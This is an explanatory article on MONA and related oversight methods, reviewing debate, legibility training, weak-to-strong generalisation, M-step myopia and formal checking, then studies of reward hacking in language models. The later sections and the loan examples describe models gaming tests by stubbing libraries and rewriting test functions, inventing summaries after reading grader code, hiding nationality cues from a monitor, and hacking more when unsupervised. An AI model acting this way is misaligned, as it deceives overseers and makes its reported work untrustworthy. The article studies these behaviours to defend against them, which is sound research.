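In another experiment, they used correct answers to train a critic to recognise wrong solutions, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. This matters for the lost strategies because getting one approved requires showing a weaker evaluator that it is good, which is a different ability from knowing that it is good.

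Debate can recover only strategies that someone can defend in terms the judge can check. A debater could defend a Go opening whose merit appears after ten well-chosen moves. The debater might not be able to defend Move 37 if the best case for it is that thousands of simulated games went slightly better, and no single line of play demonstrates its merit. Theorists also worry that a false argument could have so many steps that the judge can't find the bad one. Elasky and colleagues cite research in which debate succeeded more often than three rival forms of oversight, but its success rate fell as the system under oversight grew stronger.

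Someone who worked on MONA sketched, in a comment under the blog post, how debate could supply its approval. Debaters would argue over which of two next steps is better until a human rater decided. A debater might object, for example, that a step "sounds insightful" but only rephrases something from much earlier. A judge model would learn to imitate the rater, and MONA would train the agent on the judge's scores. The commenter would tell raters to mark down a leap they can't follow, even if it is correct, and to prefer several smaller steps that reach the same conclusion. Under that rule, even a brilliant strategy would win approval only if it could be broken into steps that raters can follow.

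### Answers written so that a weaker model can check them

Developers can also train the agent to make its work easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, the prover, to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. They also trained the prover to play a "sneaky" role, in which it earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier learned from both kinds of solution, so tricks that worked in one round became less effective in the next.

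The resulting solutions were easier to check but more often wrong. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that the model trained this way solved 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference the "legibility tax". It directly measures a loss of performance like the one MONA causes. Requiring work that a weaker model could follow reduced the number of correct answers by a quarter.

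*Mitigating Legibility Tax* proposes to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only to be correct, and a translator rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check. The paper proves that the stable outcomes of this game are exactly those in which the translator is both faithful to the solver and checkable. In its experiments, the tax disappeared.

A Go program could work the same way, playing as well as it can and leaving the explanation to another program. But the solver needs a sound reward, which the researchers could provide in these experiments because they knew the correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues leave methods that need few or no correct answers to future work. If the reward were faulty, the solver would learn the hack. At best, a faithful translation would make the hack visible, which would help an evaluator reject it but wouldn't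 keep the solver from learning it.

Some strategies may have no checkable translation. A grade-school solution has one because a teacher must be able to mark it, but an assessment that a network built up over millions of games might have none short enough to read. The division of labour therefore recovers only those strategies that the evaluator couldn't follow originally but can follow once they are translated.

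### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Researchers can try to educate the evaluator instead of simplifying the strategy. Evidence from Shin and colleagues suggests that Go professionals learned a good deal from superhuman programs after 2016, but they did so on their own, by studying games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) deliberately tried to teach human chess players using AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess by playing against itself.

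It is hard to find knowledge that people lack without knowing in advance what it is. Schut and colleagues compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were consistently stronger along the selected lines. Each pattern was a candidate concept, though nobody yet knew what it meant.

The researchers filtered the candidate concepts in two ways. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate it. They kept the concept if this student then chose moves more like the full AlphaZero's in other positions of the same kind. They tested whether a concept was new by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games, and kept only concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's play.

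Four grandmasters then took part in a three-phase study. They first solved positions that illustrated several of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those positions, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last phase than in the first, although they did not learn one of the concepts.

With only four players and a few dozen positions, the study can't show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement might come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Still, the players were among the best in the world and had little left to learn from other people. The study shows that human experts can learn at least part of what a superhuman program has learned.

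Teaching can recover some lost strategies, but only those that pass the teachability filter. The filter removes any concept that a weaker network can't learn from examples, so grandmasters never see it and incomprehensible strategies stay lost.

AlphaZero found its strategies through ordinary RL, with winning as the reward, and people were taught them afterwards. If the reward were faulty, the same procedure would extract whatever the agent had learned, including ways to exploit the reward, and people who learned these well might come to approve of them. Teaching therefore looks most useful when an agent can learn in a setting with a trustworthy measure of success, such as a game or a well-tested simulation, and people then evaluate actions in a related setting that lacks one.

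### A student that outgrows its teacher

Amplification, debate, checkable answers and teaching all try to help the evaluator understand what it is judging. Weak-to-strong generalisation does not require this understanding. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels, including the wrong ones. The strong model might copy the mistakes. But it may already be able to do the task properly because of earlier training, in which case the labels only have to identify the task.

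*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers train a small model on correct labels and let it label new examples. They train a large model on those labels, and another copy of the large model on correct ones. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

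If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is $15/20$, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches the copy trained on correct labels.

Kenton and colleagues' figure of 45% isn't a PGR in this sense, because its baseline is the result of training with the judge alone. Their judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself. Measured from 66.7%, training with the judge alone recovered 56% of the gap, and debate recovered about 76%.

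Chess puzzles were one of the harder tests for Burns and colleagues. A student much larger than its teacher recovered little of the performance gap in choosing the best move. It did better when a chain of intermediate-sized models linked the two, each teaching the next. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also reports larger improvements when the weak and strong models are closer in size. These results are a concern for a method meant to let people guide systems far more capable than themselves.

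Unfamiliar conditions also hurt the student's performance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise, and the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of them.

AI agents that did the research themselves achieved the highest recent PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to teach one about eight times its size which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

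That number should be read with caution, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw their score each time, so they could tune their methods to the test. One of their best methods also worked on maths and programming problems, while another worked on maths but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that a better way of questioning the model could have drawn more out of it.

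The agents also hacked their reward. In the maths test, they exploited the fact that the most common answer to a problem is often right. In the programming test, they identified which language model had written each solution and which of those models was more often correct. Both tricks raise the score without using the weak teacher's labels or the strong model's knowledge. Wen and colleagues caught these tricks because they understood the task and held the correct labels.

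Weak-to-strong generalisation is the only one of these five approaches that could in principle recover strategies the evaluator could never follow, because it doesn't require anyone to follow them. But this also means that nobody can check those strategies. Computing a PGR takes correct labels, and anyone who has those doesn't need a weak teacher. The student may also learn its teacher's mistakes if they form a pattern. For example, if the teacher always labels a hovering hand as a grasp, a capable student could learn to do the same. The method also draws on capabilities the strong model already has rather than searching for new strategies, whereas AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero found many of their moves by playing millions of games and learning from who won.

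### Letting a trusted model act on a stronger model's advice

A commenter on the MONA blog post suggested splitting the work between two models. A stronger model that isn't fully trusted only gives advice. A weaker, more trusted model decides what to do, and may ask questions or change the plan. The stronger model is rewarded when the weaker one approves of its advice, regardless of how the advice turns out. The weaker model is trained on outcomes, so over time it learns which kinds of advice work.

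The commenter hoped for strategies that people would say they could never have thought of, and expected fewer that left people puzzled about why they worked. The evaluator would stay more "human-like" than the adviser because it had undergone less RL.

One of the MONA researchers replied that the plan fails if the weaker model trains on results, because it will learn that always accepting the stronger model's advice works best, and will then no longer restrain the stronger model. The commenter objected that if the weaker model accepts everything, the stronger model gets full reward for any advice. The stronger model would then not be rewarded more for advice that is incomprehensible but effective, and might offer nonsense instead. A weaker model that learns from results would then stop rewarding that nonsense.

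Another researcher who worked on MONA argued that if the weaker model never trains, the arrangement amounts to MONA, because the adviser learns to answer the weaker model's questions in advance and suit its preferences, leaving it nothing to ask or change. If the weaker model trains for long enough, the adviser proposes exactly the actions that maximise reward and the weaker model carries them out. This is ordinary RL with an extra step, and it recovers both the incomprehensible strategies and the hacks. A little training would produce something in between, with no guarantee about what.

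The researcher's objection holds if training goes on long enough, but it leaves open how quickly the weaker model would give in.

The same person had earlier devised a different method called incremental steering. The stronger model takes a step, a weaker model that no longer learns finishes the task from there, and the actual result determines the stronger model's reward. This is the rule in Theorem C.4 with real results in place of an expert's estimate. It would reward a move that looks bad to the weaker model but works when that model plays on, though it would still miss a sacrifice that the weaker model can't follow up. The inventor warns that incremental steering would need more training examples than MONA to learn as much, and that the stronger model might learn to manoeuvre the weaker one into a multi-step hack.

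## Can outcomes be used again without bringing the cheating back?

Incremental steering uses real outcomes in training again, which can correct an evaluator who underrates a good move. But it can also bring the cheating back, since the CoastRunners boat learned to circle its lagoon by training on outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, which depend on results to varying degrees. The table lists them roughly from safest to least safe.

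| Source of the approval | What it can recover | What it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator predicts how the task would go if they finished it themselves | Surprising steps that the evaluator could follow up | Hacks whose payoff the evaluator foresees without seeing what is wrong |
| The evaluator predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Plans the evaluator understands but couldn't carry out | The same, plus steps that only look promising |
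| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the forecast | Plans that only the predictor understands | Hacks that the predictor foresees and doesn't report |
| The evaluator actually finishes the task, and the result counts | Good steps that the evaluator underrates but can follow up | Hacks that the evaluator completes without realising it |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any strategy that works in the simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
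| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the final reward counts | Everything ordinary RL can find | Every hack ordinary RL can find |

In their programming and loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues had the evaluator predict how useful a step would be if the agent continued.

A prediction market on how well the agent will do creates a conflict of interest, because traders make money for forecasting the reward correctly, not for explaining how the agent will earn it. In the loan task, some traders might spot the applicant's nationality hidden in a summary, bet on a high reward and not tell the evaluator. The evaluator would see only a confident forecast and approve the summary.

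Using a simulator loses most of MONA's protection. The agent still has no incentive to exploit real-world features that the simulator leaves out, but Farquhar and colleagues note that a designer could just as well use ordinary RL inside the simulator. A simulator can also introduce new hacks, as when the hide-and-seek agents learned to surf on boxes.

### A frozen model that finishes the task

Farquhar and colleagues tested one of the options that use real results. In the loan task, they had a frozen model make a decision from each of the agent's summaries, and they used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval.

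There was reason to think this might be safe. The agent couldn't agree on a secret code with its future self, which played no part in the approval, and the frozen model never learned anything. Farquhar and colleagues consider the idea related to the decoupled approval in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, though in that paper a supervisor supplies the ratings.

The hacking quickly came back. As with ordinary RL, performance dropped when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to the tone.

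Ordinary RL had taught an agent the same trick. In the invented data, the correct decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. In its summaries, the agent cited her very low debt-to-income ratio in her favour when she was Welsh, and her very low disposable income against her when she was English. Neither summary mentioned nationality, so the monitor had nothing to penalise.

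Farquhar and colleagues also checked how much the ordinary RL agent's hack depended on cooperation between its two steps. They gave its summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and calculated how much of the agent's reward was lost:

$$\text{learned decision advantage} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

Early in training the advantage was low, meaning the frozen model did almost as well with the summaries as the agent did. The agent was exploiting reactions the frozen model already had. The advantage rose later, as the agent learned to use its own hints better than the frozen model could. With ordinary RL, then, the agent first learned a hack that needed little coordination and later found a better one that needed both steps.

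The same thing could happen if a person replaced the frozen model. If the agent can nudge the evaluator toward certain actions, training will reward it for starting a hack that the evaluator unknowingly finishes. The problem comes from the reward rather than the frozen player. In the backgammon experiments by Tesauro and Galperin, a fixed player finished every game and using the results greatly improved play, because winning at backgammon is the true objective. In the loan task, the reward favoured decisions based on nationality, so any approval that relied on that reward favoured them too.

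### How far ahead can the agent look?

A designer can also reintroduce outcomes gradually, by training each action on the rewards of the next few steps. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in Camera Dropbox, the grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole.

The grid is 4 by 4, with the hole in the bottom left corner and a camera looking along the bottom row toward it. The episode ends when the camera sees a box fall in, or after 50 steps. The agent receives 1 for each box and −0.01 for each step. The true score also gives 1 for the first box, but −1 for any box after that.

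Suppose the honest solution takes 10 steps and earns $1 - 0.10 = 0.90$. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box might need 30 steps to push both boxes in. It would earn a reward of $2 - 0.30 = 1.70$, but its true score would be −0.30. Even a hack that used all 50 steps would earn 1.50, more than any honest run, so an agent that plans for the whole episode will always hack if it can.

The researchers worked out the best policy for the true score and used its value function to supply approval, adding random noise to imitate a less reliable evaluator. They then calculated the agent's best behaviour for each planning horizon from 1 step (MONA) to the full 50.

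With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When approval was noisy, agents with short horizons failed at the task, and they needed longer horizons to do it well. Even with a lot of noise, agents at some horizons performed well without hacking.

Without any approval, agents also needed a longer horizon to solve the task. But a MONA agent with no approval hacked less than one with very noisy approval, presumably because the noise sometimes rewards a step toward the camera.

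How far the agent can safely look ahead depends on how long the hack takes. In another version, the boxes were partly transparent, so the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A larger grid made less difference, since it lengthened the intended solution as well as the hack. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers usually won't know how complicated a hack is and so have to choose a horizon cautiously. In the grid world, the researchers could find the safe range only because they knew what the hack was.

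### When looking further ahead does worse

Farquhar and colleagues call this method M-step myopia. If $M$ is the number of rewards that count, the agent chooses its action at step $i$ to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j) \;+\; r^A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the approval for the last action counted. With $M=1$ this is MONA. When $M$ covers the whole episode, no approval is needed and the method becomes ordinary RL.

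Lowering the discount factor also makes an agent more short-sighted, but it never completely removes a distant reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1,000 that is twenty steps away still counts for about 122, which could easily outweigh all the nearby rewards. With $M = 10$, the sum excludes that reward entirely.

Later rewards can still have an indirect influence. Suppose $M = 3$. Training adjusts the action at step 1 according to the rewards at steps 1 to 3, and the action at step 3 according to the rewards at steps 3 to 5. The reward at step 5 therefore affects what the agent will do at step 3, which affects which action looks best at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues find the consequences hard to predict but expect them to be milder than those of ordinary RL.

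A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack, but there are exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths of three steps each. The upper path earns 91 in total and the lower path −91. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, but one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower. This happens, for example, if the rewards are 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower.

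| Steps considered | Upper path appears to earn | Lower path appears to earn | Total reward of the path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | 91 |

The one-step agent reaches the better end only because the path with the better start happens to lead there. An agent can also take the first step of a long hack because that step happens to earn a high reward. This is why Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove that a given horizon rules out all hacks above a certain length.

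Lindner told Filan that a single step should be as long as possible without giving the model time to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't recover from. He would also test how well evaluators can judge work over that length of time. Better evaluators could allow longer steps.

### Approval from a trained classifier

The original camera experiments based approval on perfect knowledge of the true score, sometimes with added noise. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, replaced this with approval learned from examples.

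Heath first confirmed the original contrast using the MONA team's released data, without repeating the full training. Agents trained with ordinary RL blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, hacking fell to 0% and intended behaviour rose to 99.9%.

He then trained two simple classifiers on sampled situations and actions. One estimated the probability that the agent would go on to behave as intended, and the other the probability that it would hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. A step that led to the intended behaviour 70% of the time and to a hack 20% of the time would earn 0.5.

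The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Its average true score was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets for wandering for 50 steps without scoring. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps and ran most configurations only once.

An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole won't manage the longer sequence needed to cheat. Heath therefore asks whether MONA prevented the hacking or the approval was too weak to teach the agent anything. Training an ordinary RL agent for the same short time would help answer this. If it didn't hack either, the 0% would be little evidence that MONA prevented hacking. The 91.5% figure can't be used for this comparison because it comes from the much longer runs.

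Heath's classifiers are also limited because training one to predict hacking requires labelled examples of hacking. Labelling is easy in a grid world with one known trick, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody has recognised.

### A second round for the sacrifice

A designer could update the approval using the agent's own results instead of training a classifier. In the chess example, MONA taught the agent the follow-up to a sacrifice but not the sacrifice. If a second round of training bases approval on how well the trained agent does from each position, approval for the sacrifice rises from 0.3 to 0.9, as it did when the expert consulted a copy of the agent.

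A hack can have the same structure. Suppose the camera task has only two decisions, whether to block the camera and whether to push in a second box. Leaving the camera clear and pushing in one box earns 0.9. If an evaluator took over after the camera was blocked, they would still push in only one box and would earn 0.8, because blocking the camera wasted time. MONA therefore doesn't teach the agent to block the camera. But if some training episodes start with the camera already blocked, the agent learns to push in the second box, since that earns an immediate reward of 1, and it would then finish with 1.7.

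| Opening step | Value if the evaluator finishes | Value if the trained agent finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: safe move | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chess: sacrifice | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Camera: leave it clear | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Camera: block it | 0.8 | 1.7 |

In the second round, the new approval rewards both the sacrifice and the blocked camera, and the numbers can't be used to tell them apart. In both cases, the first step looked poor until the agent learned what to do next.

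Repeating the update is called policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. If the task has finitely many states and actions, and every round finds the best action in each state, then after finitely many rounds the policy is optimal for the proxy reward, including any hacks that this requires.

Stopping after a few rounds would keep out only the hacks that need more unforeseen steps. A hack that needs one unforeseen step appears in the same round as a discovery that needs one. Early stopping helps if hacks tend to need more of these steps than discoveries do, and there is no general reason to expect that.

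The table suggests a more selective approach. The evaluator could examine only the steps whose value changes sharply when the agent takes over, and ask to see how the agent continues. In chess, they would see a winning move. In the grid world, they would see a second box going into the hole behind a blocked camera, and could refuse to raise the approval. This would recover strategies that the evaluator can understand after seeing the continuation, but if they still couldn't follow it, they would be no better able to judge the step.

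### Fooled in imagination

An evaluator who never looks at results can still be misled by imagining them. Richard Ngo made this argument against myopic training in 2020. In his example, as Filan recalls it, an AI system is writing a book that would turn out to be propaganda for AI, and the evaluator reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. The evaluator might approve the paragraph because the imagined book persuades them, or because they can tell it will sell well and don't realise it is propaganda. Training each step only on approval would then still reward a plan that runs through the whole book.

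An evaluator who foresees the profits of Filan's corporate structure but not the shady dealing makes the same mistake. Evaluators who foresee both or neither are safer. Improving an evaluator's forecasting could therefore make MONA less safe for a while, if the evaluator gets better at predicting rewards faster than at understanding how the agent earns them.

Lindner agrees that a hacking policy could be best under such approval, but he thinks training is unlikely to find it because training makes small changes to what the agent already does. In his view, Ngo's argument assumes a model that already plans far ahead and tries to deceive people.

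Filan replied with a story in which nobody plans anything. An AI system makes chemicals, and one of them happens to be slightly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The evaluator imagines taking it, feeling woozy and giving it a high rating, so they give it a high rating now. Training then makes the system produce slightly more toxic chemicals, and the process repeats. Filan admits that the story is unrealistic and the evaluator foolish, but each change in it is small.

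Lindner did not dispute the logic of the story. He described it as a case where the reward for the outcome leaks into the approval, and said the question was how often this would happen. He also argued that imagining an outcome is safer than experiencing it. An evaluator who saw a simulation of themselves taking a drug and then praising it would be suspicious, whereas one who had already taken the drug might just praise it.

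This is a good reply when the hack works by changing the evaluator. It is weaker for the book that sells well, because nothing has influenced the evaluator, which has forecast sales correctly. Filan also pointed out that a suspicious evaluator may reject good plans, such as a business plan that seems strange but that a simulator predicts will do very well.

Evaluators can object to what an agent is doing as well as forecast its results. Someone watching the CoastRunners boat turn back into the lagoon would disapprove even if they knew exactly how many points it was about to score. MONA is safer when approval draws on this kind of judgement. It loses this advantage when evaluators only predict how much reward the agent will get, and it would then be hard to explain why they shouldn't wait for the actual results, which are more accurate than a forecast.

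### Results that a computer can check

In some fields, most clearly mathematics, a computer can check the result exactly, so nobody has to rely on an evaluator's imagination. Proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify that each step follows from the ones before. An agent could be trained with ordinary RL over thousands of steps and rewarded when Lean accepts its proof. The proof might be incomprehensible, but the theorem would still be true. Rewarding results checked this way could recover strategies that no evaluator would approve, as rewarding wins does in Go.

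Results from OpenAI show how important it is to carry out the check. In August 2026, the company announced solutions to ten old problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Quartz (2026), it formalised all ten proofs in Lean with no gaps.

On October 6, OpenAI then published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

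OpenAI had warned that some of its unformalised results might contain problems. It had also consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs. Without a formalisation, specialists have to read the argument themselves. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. If training rewarded proofs for convincing a reader, it would favour errors that readers miss.

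Even Lean checks a proof only against the statement someone wrote. It doesn't check whether that statement captures the original problem, or whether the result is new or important. In software, too, a formal proof removes errors in checking a program against its specification, but the specification can still be a faulty proxy for what the designer wants. Suppose a designer asks for a program that sorts a list, and for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the designer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

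Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve relies on less formal automatic checks. Language models propose changes to a program, an evaluation program scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve discovered a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a well-known older method needed 49. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra, without understanding how AlphaEvolve found it.

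AlphaEvolve had more room to cheat on other problems. Terence Tao and three other mathematicians who used it on dozens of problems reported in 2025 that it sometimes exploited weaknesses in the checker instead of solving the problem. For instance, a problem might require a function that is positive everywhere, while the checker tests it only at certain points. A function that dips below zero between those points would pass. This is similar to the programming hack, except that the gaps were left by the people who wrote the checker instead of by the model. Tao and his colleagues could recognise the false solutions and write stricter checks because they understood exactly what the problem required.

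A designer could combine exact checks with MONA. MONA already allows an immediate reward for what the agent achieves within a step, so the designer could treat the whole search for a proof as one long step and reward the agent when Lean accepts the proof. Approval would then be needed only for decisions that Lean can't check, such as which theorem is worth proving. The designer would still have to isolate the search from everything else, because Lean checks the finished proof, not how the agent obtained it.

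The method works only where people can state completely what they want. A bank could let an agent search freely for a faster way to sort its records, then verify that the new program gives the right output for every possible list. The bank couldn't verify the fairness of a loan summary this way. A checker could search the summary for words that refer to nationality, but the agent in the loan experiment had already learned to do without them.

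## What do developers of language models do now, and when is the trade worth making?

Few developers of language models can check results as strictly as Lean checks a proof. A program usually counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, and passing them may be easier than solving the problem. Models pass tests without solving the problem both in training and later, when they work for users.

### How often do language models cheat?

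Reward hacking can be rare on ordinary tasks. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, METR found that o3 tried to reward hack in 1% to 2% of its attempts at two collections of tasks. At that rate, an agent that attempts thousands of tasks would still do so many times, and individual cases can be elaborate. The same post describes a model that OpenAI was training to repair code until its tests passed. The model replaced a software library with a dummy version, then did the same to 19 other files until every test passed.

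*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings that each offer a way to cheat. In one, a model must complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The grader checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grader's code, then invented a summary of an article it had never seen. In another setting, a sales assistant that is short of its quota can record an invalid sale.

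Every leading model tested, all from 2025, cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 cheated least. Because each setting contains a temptation to cheat, these rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how often they cheat in everyday work.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also used the suite to study reasoning training, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers and RL rewards it for correct results. They compared four models with their versions from before this training. All four cheated more after it, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

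Some of that increase may reflect skill, since the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The comparison also can't show whether the models learned to cheat from faulty rewards or whether RL on sound rewards would have had the same effect. Giving a finished model more room to reason made a smaller difference. All six models tested this way cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

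### Training on a proxy, before and after

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned an older set of grid-world safety tests into text for language models. In one test, a small boat race, the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measures progress around the track. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow tile instead of going around the track.

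GPT-5-mini's looping is weak evidence of cheating, because the prompt didn't mention the goal or the reward. The loop also earned an average reward of only about 9, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 by completing laps.

The training experiments are more convincing. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward alone. Before training, the models scored close to the minimum on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After training, the two largest earned a visible reward of about 22 in the boat race but a hidden score near zero. In another task, the agent loses points from its visible reward for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but always loses them from its hidden score. The largest model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score.

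Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, since the models settled on the first rewarding behaviour they found. They tried crediting individual steps more precisely, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own history and rewarding randomness, but none of these closed the gap. Poor exploration can't be the whole explanation, because the trained models got nearly as much reward from looping as Qwen3-235B-Thinking had got from full laps, and the shortcut gives the most reward when nobody is monitoring the agent. An agent that explored more would still have had little reason to prefer the honest behaviour.

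How readily a model learns to hack also depends on the loophole. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In *Steering RL Training*, a study from December 2025, a small Qwen model found a loophole in every run within about 100 training steps that let it replace the function testing its code with one of its own. Its hacking rate rose from 0.09% to 79%.

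EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models that learn to hack one problem don't easily generalize to hacking others. That would explain the difference, because in *Steering RL Training* the same replacement function works on every problem.

### Asking the model not to

The easiest remedy is an instruction. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offered models a way out of tasks they couldn't complete. In the setting with the empty file, telling the model to skip such tasks cut the cheating rate to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well in the programming settings. Across the settings where they tried it, offering a way out reduced cheating a good deal for OpenAI's and xAI's models and hardly at all for the others.

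They also told models not to use the specific cheat that each setting allowed. This instruction reduced cheating by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely cheated anyway. It nearly eliminated false sales but made less difference in programming. Outside an experiment, developers usually don't know which cheat to forbid.

These results don't include a matching measurement of honest success. The tasks that offered a way out couldn't be solved honestly, so giving up couldn't reduce honest success. On a hard but solvable task, the same offer might encourage a model to quit too soon.

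### Repairing the environment

Closing the loophole removes the incentive to hack. In *Steering RL Training*, the same model trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that OpenAI repeatedly patched its training environments as new hacks appeared, and that the Kimi K2 team wrote detailed marking guides for the models that judge Kimi K2's answers. They give no figures for how well either practice worked.

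Developers may also need to clean the training data. A model often learns by imitation before RL begins, and if some of the examples contain hacks, it learns those too. In the testbed *Countdown-Code* (2026), filtering out such examples before the imitation stage kept hacking near zero throughout RL, and the true reward still reached about 0.78. Developers only have to filter the data once, but they need to be able to recognise the hacks.

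### Penalising the hacks that a detector finds

Developers who can't close every loophole can subtract reward whenever a detector flags a hack. With a perfect detector, the model in *Steering RL Training* hacked about 0% of the time and programmed slightly better than the model trained without the loophole. The researchers hadn't expected this and don't know the cause. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the hacking rate averaged 15%.

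Less accurate detectors also reduce honest performance more. A false alarm penalises the whole answer, so the model may learn to avoid code that had nothing wrong with it. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them preserved about 2.3 percentage points more performance at the same detector accuracy, but the model learned to hack in more of those runs.

The rewards in a follow-up study show when a penalty works. In the programming task of Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a program earned 3 for passing its tests and 0.5 for running at all, and a flagged answer lost 3. If the detector catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns on average

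$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, and sets off a false alarm 10% of the time, earns

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Honesty therefore pays. More generally, let $p$ be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, $c$ the share of hacks caught and $f$ the rate of false alarms. With a penalty equal to the reward for success, honesty pays when

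$$p > (1 - c) + f$$

Although this detector catches nine in ten hacks, hacking still earns more reward than honest attempts unless the model can solve more than 20% of the problems honestly.

This fits what Wong and colleagues found when they varied problem difficulty without using a detector. The model learned to hack in every run on hard problems, but in only 60% of runs on an easier set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set, and honest performance after training was about 4 points higher. Using easier problems is thus a simple protection, but a model is unlikely to discover a new strategy on a problem it can already solve half the time. Penalties are weakest on the hard problems, where discoveries would be most valuable.

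Real detectors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy. For the real detectors, Wong and colleagues used language models as judges, as well as probes (small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input). In most runs with a simple penalty, the models still learned to hack, partly because they found hacks that the detectors missed.

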